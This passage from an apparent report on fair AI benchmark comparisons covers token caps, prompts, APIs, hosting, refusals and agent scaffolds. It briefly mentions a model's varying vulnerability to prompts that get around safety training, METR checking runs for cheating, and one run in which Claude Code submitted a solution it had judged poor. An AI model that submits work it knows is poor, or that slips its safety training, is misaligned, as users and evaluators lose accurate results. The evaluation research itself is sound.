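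The trend steepens because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in budget, starting from the point where it began to solve tasks. Newer models generally gained more on the cyber exercises, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, but there was little or no such pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The samples were small, with ten models on the cyber exercises and six on the rest.

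In the earlier formula, this is a model-by-setting interaction, and an equal cap does not remove it. But in AISI's studies the newer models were usually ahead at small budgets too, since they often began to solve tasks with fewer tokens. A low cap mostly made their lead look smaller. It is less clear how often a cap changes the order of two models from the same period, which is what leaderboard readers usually want to know.

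An invented example shows how a reversal would work. Model A scores 40 with a budget of 1 million tokens and gains 5 points with each doubling until it reaches 55 at 8 million, where it stays. Model B scores 30 at 1 million and gains 8 points with each doubling. With b as the budget in millions of tokens:

A(b) = 40 + 5·log₂(b) up to b = 8, then 55

B(b) = 30 + 8·log₂(b)

| Budget (million tokens) | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
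|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 | +7 |
| 4 | 50 | 46 | +4 |
| 8 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 16 | 55 | 62 | −7 |
| 32 | 55 | 70 | −15 |

Both models score 55 at about 8.7 million tokens. An evaluator who capped both at 4 million tokens would report that A is better by 4 points, while one who capped both at 32 million would report that B is better by 15.

The result also depends on whether budgets are equal in tokens or in money. Suppose that B's tokens cost four times as much as A's. For the price of 32 million tokens of A, a buyer gets 8 million tokens of B, and A scores 55 while B scores 54. Switching from equal tokens to equal money lowers B's score by 16 points, or 8 for each halving of its budget. A similar cut would not lower A's score, which does not rise beyond 8 million tokens. The choice of unit matters most when a model's score is still rising, so a tester can avoid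 many disputes over it by setting budgets large enough for every model's score to level off.

### Choosing a cap

Testers can find out whether a model has levelled off by plotting its capability curve, the score at each budget. They can get every point from one experiment by setting a high cap and recording how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. A run that first succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at smaller budgets and as a success at 3 million or more. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. The method assumes that a model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, which may not hold if the scaffold shows the model how much budget remains.

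To judge whether a curve had flattened, the researchers looked at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

This gives the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated anything below 1 as a plateau, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. In the invented example, A's growth at 32 million tokens is zero and B's is about 27, so that budget is enough for A but too small for B. By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the cyber exercises at 50 million.

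The test is so strict that a few late successes can decide the result. A curve for a 100-task benchmark rested on 500 runs, so two runs that first succeeded during the last doubling were enough to count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per curve, one was enough. Comparing separate runs at a low and a high cap would be noisier still. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Reading both scores from the same runs removes much of that noise.

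A curve can also flatten because something other than the token cap is stopping the model. The software may end runs after a fixed time, or the scaffold may lose important facts when it summarises a long conversation. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the length limit for a single reply, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench had not switched on a setting that might have helped. Testers should therefore record why each run ended. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs without feedback used up their tokens, so a larger budget might have helped those runs. It could not have helped the HealthBench runs, because none of them used up their tokens.

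Once every model's score has levelled off, a single score at a common cap is a fair summary. If some models are still improving at the largest budget tested, the tester should publish the curves and report which model leads at each budget. Even publishing the cap would be progress. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

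Irregular has proposed choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI explains that this figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to solve much, falls as successes accumulate, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that are unlikely to succeed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical, but a tester who stops there may miss real ability. Suppose ten runs cost $20 and produce four successes under a small cap, but cost $60 and produce six under a larger one. The larger cap doubles the cost per success from $5 to $10, but it also yields two more successes.

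### Cost and ordinary use

A single run with a large budget is often inexpensive, but a comparison needs many runs, which makes the total large. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. At $10 each, five runs on each of 100 tasks cost $5,000 for one model and $50,000 for ten. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

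Testers can limit the expense by stopping a run once it succeeds, so only unsolved tasks use the full budget. They can also begin with a small sample to see whether extra tokens help. On a benchmark like HealthBench, where scores level off early, there is little reason to pay for millions of tokens. AISI is trying to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs, but still lists this as an open question. The invented example shows how such a prediction can be wrong. Between 1 and 4 million tokens, A's lead shrinks by 3 points with each doubling. If that trend continued, the crossover would come at about 10 million tokens, but it comes earlier because A stops improving at 8 million.

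Most people won't use 50 million tokens on one task. A buyer can read the curve at their own budget, but a safety official should look at larger budgets, partly because tokens may become cheaper after the test. The curve can serve both only if it starts at a low enough budget. The feedback an agent gets during a test should also fit the test's purpose. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, so a hacking test can realistically report each success to the agent, but a patient asking for medical advice has no such signal.

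Evaluators also have good reasons to keep a low cap. AISI holds its main series of cyber time horizons at 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what leading models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them from its current tasks.

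## Prompts, interfaces, hosting and refusals

An evaluator's question passes through a prompt template, sampling parameters, a programming interface, the host's software and often a safety filter before the model uses any of its budget. Any of these can change or block the question, so an evaluator can send every model the same request and still test them under quite different conditions.

### Wording and answer format

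Epoch AI found that four popular testing libraries use different prompts even for GPQA-Diamond, a simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One prompt ends by telling the model to think step by step, and another asks only for the letter of the answer. Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures (a setting for randomness) on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated runs with the same settings. On 198 questions, a single run that scores 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a test this small could miss a real effect of a few points.

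Earlier studies reported much larger effects. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that open models could be highly sensitive to formatting changes that didn't alter a prompt's meaning. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark.

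Hua and colleagues suspected that grading methods made models look more sensitive to prompt templates than they are. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each, and compared two ways of scoring. Conventional scoring reads the probability the model assigns to each option, or searches its answer for a fixed pattern. The alternative uses another language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the correct one. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. Much of the apparent sensitivity had come from conventional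 scoring that missed correct answers, as in Verma's experiment with Qwen3-14B.

Better grading did not remove the problem everywhere. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50. The paper's main figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it includes three proprietary models, which probably raise the correlation because they are easy to tell apart from the open ones. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, only 52% got the same verdict under all 12 templates. Individual answers can therefore change a good deal while the average stays about the same.

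These were small models from 2024 and early 2025. *CombEval* (2026) tested newer models on original and reworded versions of counting problems. Every model had similar accuracy on both versions. The weaker models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, solved both versions of a problem noticeably less often than they solved either one, while the strongest recent models were more consistent.

For current reasoning models on short questions, wording seems to matter mainly when two scores are close. But instructions about how to work can help one model and not another. OpenAI discloses in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* that it gave GPT-5 a short prompt on SWE-bench Verified that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. The same prompt did not benefit o3, its earlier reasoning model, so giving it to both models would help only GPT-5, while leaving it out would hold GPT-5 back. A shared prompt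 may also favor the model it was refined for. Anthropic warns developers that a prompt they have adjusted extensively for OpenAI's models probably needs reworking for Claude.

### Sampling parameters

Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. A related setting, top-p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens. The libraries that Epoch compared use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Setting every model to 0 removes most of the randomness, but it does not suit every model.

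Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received frequent reports of odd benchmark scores after it released K2 Thinking. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these reports to wrong sampling parameters. Moonshot AI's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is thinking. Anthropic also restricts temperature in its recent models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1.

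An evaluator can apply the same rule to every model even if the resulting settings differ. For example, Epoch AI runs each model at its provider's default temperature. This is technically a provider-optimised setting, but it doesn't seem unfair to anyone, and it avoids testing a model at a temperature its developer advises against.

### What a shared interface leaves out

A programming interface, or API, defines what a tester's software can send to a model and what it gets back. Epoch cites gains that OpenAI and MiniMax report from switching away from the common ChatCompletions format, but the developers' original claims are narrower than Epoch's account.

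OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench from the company's newer interface, based on internal tests of reasoning models with the same prompt and setup. The guide doesn't specify the benchmark version or whether 3% means percentage points.

MiniMax (2025) measured something more specific than a change of interface. Its M2 model reasons between tool calls, and it works best when each new request includes its earlier reasoning. Standard ChatCompletions has no place for that reasoning, so the software drops it. MiniMax compared scores with the reasoning kept and with it dropped:

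| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau², a version of tau-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax also offers its own variant of OpenAI's format with an extra field for reasoning. A tester could therefore keep the familiar format and avoid the loss if the test software sends that field back. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the developer's technical report also found losses, but some of the largest were in software engineering, where this table shows the smallest. All these figures are MiniMax's own. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI credits its higher results to sending reasoning back, together with compaction.

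Anthropic accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but its compatibility layer silently ignores most of the fields it does not support, including reasoning effort. If a tester uses this format to send the same high-effort request to Claude and to an OpenAI model, only the OpenAI model applies the effort setting. Recent Claude models still think by default, but older ones think only if the request turns thinking on through a separate field. A tester who relied on the effort setting would therefore run the older models without thinking.

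The layer doesn't support caching either, so a cap on weighted tokens could end an agent run early, as in the earlier 20-call example. It also ignores the setting that makes tool requests follow an exact format. Anthropic documents these limitations, and its native interface avoids them, but no error message would alert a tester who hasn't read the documentation.

The same model may respond differently through two interfaces from one company. A commenter on *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* sent the same prompt to gpt-4o-mini through two OpenAI interfaces. The model returned only a one-word rejection through the newer Responses API, but added detailed reasoning through ChatCompletions. This is one anecdote about an old model, but the check is easy to repeat before a large test.

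Epoch advises evaluators to use the correct interface for each model, yet it lists ChatCompletions as the one it uses for OpenAI's models. That probably lowers scores little on a benchmark like GPQA-Diamond, because each question takes a single call and there is no earlier reasoning to lose. The risk is greater in an agent test with hundreds of calls.

### Chat templates and serving software

A model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. The serving software builds this sequence from the messages using a chat template, a small program that comes with the model. The template inserts the tool descriptions and the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. When the model replies, the software has to recognise any tool request in the text and convert it into a form that the scaffold can carry out. A fault in building the sequence or in handling the tool request looks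 like a failure of the model.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one such case. vLLM is open-source serving software, and its user wanted to reproduce the results of Moonshot's own service on a test of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's service made 1,286 successful tool calls. The same model on vLLM made 218. The investigation found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering.
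- The template inserted a fragment of code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty.
- vLLM discarded valid tool calls if their identifiers departed slightly from Moonshot's format.

After repairs, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000. Another 318 calls were invalid, and the investigation found that the model sometimes called tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service recorded no invalid calls, partly because it prevents this with a component that restricts which tokens the model can produce. An evaluator who uses the developer's service as the reference is therefore also measuring the developer's software, even without using its scaffold.

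Serving programs can also handle the same request differently. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent requests that offered tools through four of them. Ollama, which runs models on users' own computers, rejected the requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before they reached the models. The test software recorded each rejection as if the model had responded without using a tool, so a careless analysis would have reported 0% tool use. llama.cpp ran the same two models without rejecting the requests. With default settings, vLLM rejected the request for both models they tried, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

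They also compared ways of telling a model about its tools. The table gives the percentage of turns with a valid tool call for three of their models, averaged over eight episodes each.

| Model | Tools in the request's tool field | Tool field plus a description in the prompt | Description in the prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 23 | 82 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 82 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | rejected | not possible | 100 |

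Llama leads Qwen by 37 points under the first method, ties under the second and trails by 40 under the third, though all three settings are resource-equivalent. Tang and Zheng decline to rank the models, because eight episodes leave very wide margins of error and few people would choose such small models as agents. The pattern is still easy to explain, because Llama-3.2 has built-in support for the tool field, which the text-only method doesn't use, while Qwen mostly lacked clear instructions about format.

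Even when the request arrives intact, the program that performs the model's calculations can affect the answer. Small rounding differences may change one token, which can alter everything the model writes after it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five such programs with a reference implementation, running five open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks with the same weights, prompts and hardware.

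The largest spread was 16.6 points on school mathematics, for a small reasoning model that DeepSeek had derived from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Ollama caused most of that spread, which was 4.9 points without it. Qwen3 30B varied by less than a tenth of a point on the same benchmark. The ranking of the five models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. In the exception, two models that were 2.5 points apart in the reference on GPQA-Diamond swapped places, with the new leader ahead by half a point. The choice of program is unlikely to change the order of models whose scores are far apart.

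### Third-party hosts

Most testers pay a hosting company to run large open-weight models, so the company's choices of serving software, limits and numerical precision can affect the results. Epoch considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation in results for open models, apart from the scaffold in agent tests.

Epoch ran gpt-oss 120B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two Kimi K2 models on GPQA-Diamond through various hosts, averaging four runs for each. Every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, or returned empty or truncated answers. Others capped the length of answers below the limit they advertised. gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer some of the questions properly, so Epoch excluded several hosts from its tests of that model because their caps were too low. The reasoning-effort setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock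 through OpenRouter, the service that relayed the requests, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same there.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly but its host loses 10% of requests even after retries, the recorded score is 72%. Epoch chose this rule to show the differences between hosts. For its public results, it normally makes sure that no errors remain, so a careful tester would find smaller differences than Epoch did in this experiment. But retrying helps only with errors that the software reports. It doesn't help when the effort setting is lost, because the model still returns a complete and plausible, but worse, answer.

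Hosts may also quantize a model, storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory and money. Evaluators often judge a host by whether it reproduces a known score, which is a weak test for quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored nearly the same as the full-precision originals on ordinary benchmarks. A host that matches the developer's result is good enough for someone who needs only a score on that benchmark, but the match doesn't show that the host will reproduce the original model's behavior as closely in a long agent test.

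Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Ventor-QTest*) looked for differences between hosts of a DeepSeek model that a benchmark score might miss. They sent the same 12 short prompts to each host many times, counted how often each reply appeared, and compared these frequencies with the probabilities from DeepSeek's official service. All six third-party hosts differed from the official service by more than chance would explain. The differences had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

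These deviations may matter more in longer tasks. Through DigitalOcean, the host with the most extreme deviations, the model passed 82.6% of the Terminal-Bench tasks that required the least output from it and 13.6% of those that required the most. Longer tasks are usually harder on any host, though, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison host did not grow steadily with length. Wu and colleagues call the result exploratory. A deviation can also be harmless. *DiFR* (2025) found substantial differences among hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and notes that heavy quantization could cause them, but so could a different chat template.

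Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests for companies that host its models. It first checks that the host enforces the right sampling parameters, then tests image reading, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and software engineering. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool-call test replays Moonshot's prompts to the host and compares the results with those of the official service. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has an interest in showing that rivals serve them badly, but the vLLM investigation used an earlier version of the same test to find real faults. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison called for a general suite of this kind and noted that OpenAI had published a compatibility test for hosts of gpt-oss.

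These problems affect open-weight models more because many companies serve them, each with its own software, whereas the developer of a closed model usually controls the whole serving process. The problems are worst for new models, which often come with an unfamiliar template or a new requirement, such as that M2's earlier reasoning be passed back to it. Epoch observes that new releases commonly have bugs that hosts fix over time, as it saw with GLM-4.6. But evaluators want to publish as soon as a model comes out. In the week of a release, a comparison between a new open-weight model and an established closed one is likely to understate the open model's performance.

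Using the developer's own service would avoid most of these faults, but Epoch notes that it often has weaker data-security guarantees than third-party hosts, which matters to an evaluator with secret test questions. As a compromise, the evaluator could run a public benchmark on both services, ideally with tasks about as long as the secret ones, and use the third-party host for the secret questions only if the results agree. Repeating the test a few weeks after release would catch some of the remaining faults.

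These repairs need not favour one model, because an evaluator can make sure that every model in the comparison receives the whole question, in the format it was trained on, and runs at the requested effort. Rewriting the instructions until one model's score rises is tuning. Retaining a model's reasoning falls between the two, because it restores something the model is designed to use but also gives it more information than a model that discards its reasoning.

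### Refusals and safety classifiers

A correctly sent request may still go unanswered because developers train models to decline some requests. Many providers also add classifiers, separate programs that block requests or answers they identify as dangerous. In a test of hacking or biological knowledge, a blocked answer normally scores zero, like a wrong one, so the score reflects the safeguards as well as the model's ability.

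Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 100 hacking tasks. Model A runs with its safeguards off and solves 50. Model B runs through its public service, where it solves 40, fails 30 and declines 30. If the safeguards affected only the declined tasks, B's score without them would lie in this range:

solved ÷ total ≤ score without safeguards ≤ (solved + declined) ÷ total

For B, that is from 40% to 70%, so the test doesn't show which model is more capable. Leaving out the declined tasks gives B 40 out of 70, or 57%, which puts it ahead of A. But this assumes the declined tasks were no harder than the rest, and safeguards may well block the most serious tasks, which could also be the hardest.

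Testers can also miss refusals. An agent may decline halfway through a long task, and the scaffold may record its last message as a wrong answer. OpenAI's format has a field for reporting refusals, but Anthropic's compatibility layer always leaves it empty, so a tester who relied on that field would count none. Refusals can also depend on the software the host uses to run the model. Pape and colleagues found that one model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safety training varied by 8.9 points depending on which software ran it.

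Safeguards should be on in a test of what the public can get from a product today, but off as far as possible in a test of the model's underlying ability, such as the danger-threshold tests that OpenAI's framework and the European Commission's code describe. Those policies cover a developer's tests of its own model, so a reader can't use them to determine whether a rival's score in the same table came from a comparable version. Outsiders often have access only to the public version.

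The resulting bias can favor either model. A developer that compares its own unrestricted model with a rival's public service will make the rival's model look less capable. An outside evaluator will make a closed model look weaker by testing it through its public service while running an open-weight model on their own computers, without a provider's classifier. That difference may be real for a person who wants to misuse one of the models today, but it is a misleading measure of which developer has built the more capable model.

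A report can prevent much of the confusion by stating which version of each model it tested, which classifiers were running, how many tasks each model declined and how it scored the declined tasks. An evaluator who can switch off the safeguards for only one model can still test that model with and without them. The result with safeguards on is the fairer match for the other model's public score. The difference between the two results shows how much the safeguards lowered the first model's score, but not how much safeguards lowered the other model's score.

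## Choosing the agent software and tools

Even when every request reaches the model intact, an agent's score depends on the scaffold. Published results differ on how much the scaffold matters. METR found no clear benefit from running two leading models in their developers' own coding products. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 points.

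### How four kinds of scaffold work

The login repair from the first section shows how scaffolds differ. The simple loop described there works like ReAct, in which the model takes one action, sees the result and chooses the next. The model plans as it goes, and the scaffold carries out each action without comparing it with alternatives.

Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds, adds several model calls before every action. An adviser call suggests a strategy, and several actor calls then propose actions, such as editing the file right away or running the tests first. Several rater calls compare the proposals, and Triframe carries out the highest-rated one. METR developed it for OpenAI's o1-preview and considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

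In Starace's version of a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a detailed plan without any tools. The same model then gets the plan in a new conversation and carries it out with tools. The planner can't open the login file, so if the fault is somewhere unexpected, the executor starts with a plan for the wrong repair.

Commercial products add features to a basic loop. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resembles ReAct but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents (separate runs of a model) to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has optimised its product for its own models.

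### Why a model may do worse in another scaffold

A model trained inside a scaffold can learn that scaffold's tools, edit format and way of ending a job, and these habits may not help in other software. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse when the tools changed. It also cites Polar, a system that trains models inside existing scaffolds. Training with Polar raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, which the model's own developer makes, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The gain in Qwen Code was probably smaller because the model had less left to learn about it.

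Li and colleagues ran five models in four scaffolds that accept models from any developer, and also ran Claude and GPT in their developers' own products. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each one solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Developer's own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
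| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | not tested |

Claude scores 8 points higher than GPT in OpenHands and 30 points lower in Pi. Neither model did best in its own developer's product on this benchmark, although Claude did on the study's other two. Each figure comes from one counted run per task, so differences of a few points may be chance, but Claude's 27-point drop from OpenHands to Pi is probably too large to be.

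The transcripts suggest several reasons for these differences. Kimi often issued commands to edit a file without supplying the new text. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs after this error. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

In one image-editing task, Kimi started a program that waited forever for input, both in openJiuwen and in Pi. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, so Kimi found the mistake and passed. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so it waited until the 40-minute deadline and Kimi never received an error. The failure in Pi is therefore poor evidence about whether Kimi can recover from its mistakes. GPT suits Pi better because it sets its own time limits on most commands.

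Some of the differences come from interrupted connections rather than habits. In Pi, 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs ended early because the connection to the provider was interrupted. Li and colleagues scored these runs as failures and attributed them to the scaffold's inability to resume, but an evaluator who wanted to compare models would rerun them.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

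An independent evaluator's plain scaffold might understate what models can do, because developers tune their products to their own models. METR, which measures most models in ReAct or Triframe, checked this in February 2026. It had already estimated the time horizons of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

METR gave each model the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It modified the two products slightly to show the agent how many tokens remained and to retry requests that timed out. Where a product did much worse than METR's own scaffold, a researcher read the transcripts to look for technical faults. METR rescored runs where the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It also checked all the runs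 for cheating.

To compare the scaffolds, METR used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the estimate each time. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%.

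These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold came out ahead, but not by how much. A share near 50% could mean that the scaffolds are almost equally good or that the test was too imprecise to separate them. The Codex result leans towards Triframe and does not suggest that OpenAI's product would have raised GPT-5's score.

METR considered whether the products needed more tokens. The capability curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

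METR compared each product with whichever of METR's own scaffolds appeared to suit the model better. In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Putting both models in ReAct would have treated them equally but might have understated GPT-5's performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small development set, with Claude Code and Codex among the options. Its published time horizons therefore already depart from strictly resource-equivalent settings.

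METR states several limits:

- GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might use that product much better than GPT-5 does. METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon, though even a doubling would be a large effect.
- METR's connections to the two products were still "rough around the edges", and an added instruction not to give up early might help moderately.
- The tasks run without human input, whereas people mostly use these products interactively and often check the agent's work.

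The transcripts show that a product built for interactive use can go wrong when it runs without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although nobody was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, it used up most of these queries with an automated script that didn't print the results.

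Critics argued in April 2026 that METR's time horizons understated the state of the art because METR did not use Claude Code or Codex. They believed much of the practical progress in 2025 had come from these products rather than from better models. They corrected the claim after learning of the February test, though one of them still found its result surprising. A METR staff member replied that METR had tested both products as well as other scaffolds. METR's earlier trials of Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, showed no major improvement. The trial with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly addresses the concern about models made for Codex.

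The critics also objected that METR's confidence intervals were too wide and that it had too few long tasks. The staff member agreed that the intervals are large, but said that they mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. He also accepted that the shortage of long tasks is a problem. The shortage weakens the February result somewhat, because to-do lists and subagents may help most on long tasks. The test is good evidence that METR's scaffolds did not badly understate these two models' abilities on METR's own tasks, but it provides little evidence about week-long projects or work that a person supervises.

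### A preregistered study on GAIA

Starace's study of June 2026 found much larger effects. It used GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, publishing his predictions and methods before collecting the data. He tested five models in ReAct, in a planner-then-executor scaffold and in a planner-actor-rater scaffold. In the last, one model call plans, another acts with tools, and a third judges the answer and can send it back for more work. Starace modelled this scaffold on Triframe, but his version checks finished answers instead of choosing between proposed actions.

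The plan was for every combination of model and scaffold to attempt each of 139 questions three times, for a total of 6,255 runs. Of these, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table shows the percentage of attempts at the 86 harder questions (Level 2) that were correct, counting technical errors as wrong answers.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
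| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The largest gap for Opus in this table is 14 points. The 28-point figure excludes attempts that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. This fault affected 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and none in ReAct. Without those attempts, Opus scores 83.7% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 55.8% in ReAct.

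The gap would be 14 points if all 43 lost attempts would have failed, and about 31 if all would have succeeded. The 28-point figure is right only if they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. But they were probably harder than average, because the fault tended to occur once a conversation was so long that the software had removed earlier material, so the true gap is likely somewhat below 28 points, though still large.

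Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the three Claude models on the easier questions once he removed the faulty attempts. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on the scaffold most. His prediction that planning ahead would help most on questions with attached documents was also wrong.

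The study has several weaknesses. One independent researcher ran it. Starace preregistered runs with reasoning on but left it off to control costs. This may have exaggerated the benefit of scaffolds that plan, because a reasoning model can do some planning without one. Fifteen of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete, all involving Claude models. The questions and answers are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

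The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct baseline had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Opus's 28-point gain over ReAct may therefore come as much from better search as from planning or checking.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so the difference between them is better evidence about the loop itself. In the table, switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's score by 20 points and Opus's by 4, but raised GPT-5.5's by 4 and Gemini's by 11. Only the Claude models had technical errors, but excluding the faulty attempts increases Haiku's drop to 26 points. The effect of the scaffold clearly depends on the model, and the switch moves Gemini from just behind GPT-5.5 to just ahead of it.

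### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI's figures for SWE-bench Verified lie between these results, at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) interprets Epoch's figures as percentage points. It also reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. However, METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no advantage.

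One likely reason is that the comparisons used different alternative scaffolds. METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold that already seemed to suit Opus 4.5, while a standard scaffold has to serve every model. A weak or outdated baseline leaves more room for improvement. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for the benchmark in February 2026. Because these changed together, the scaffold's share of the gain is unknown.

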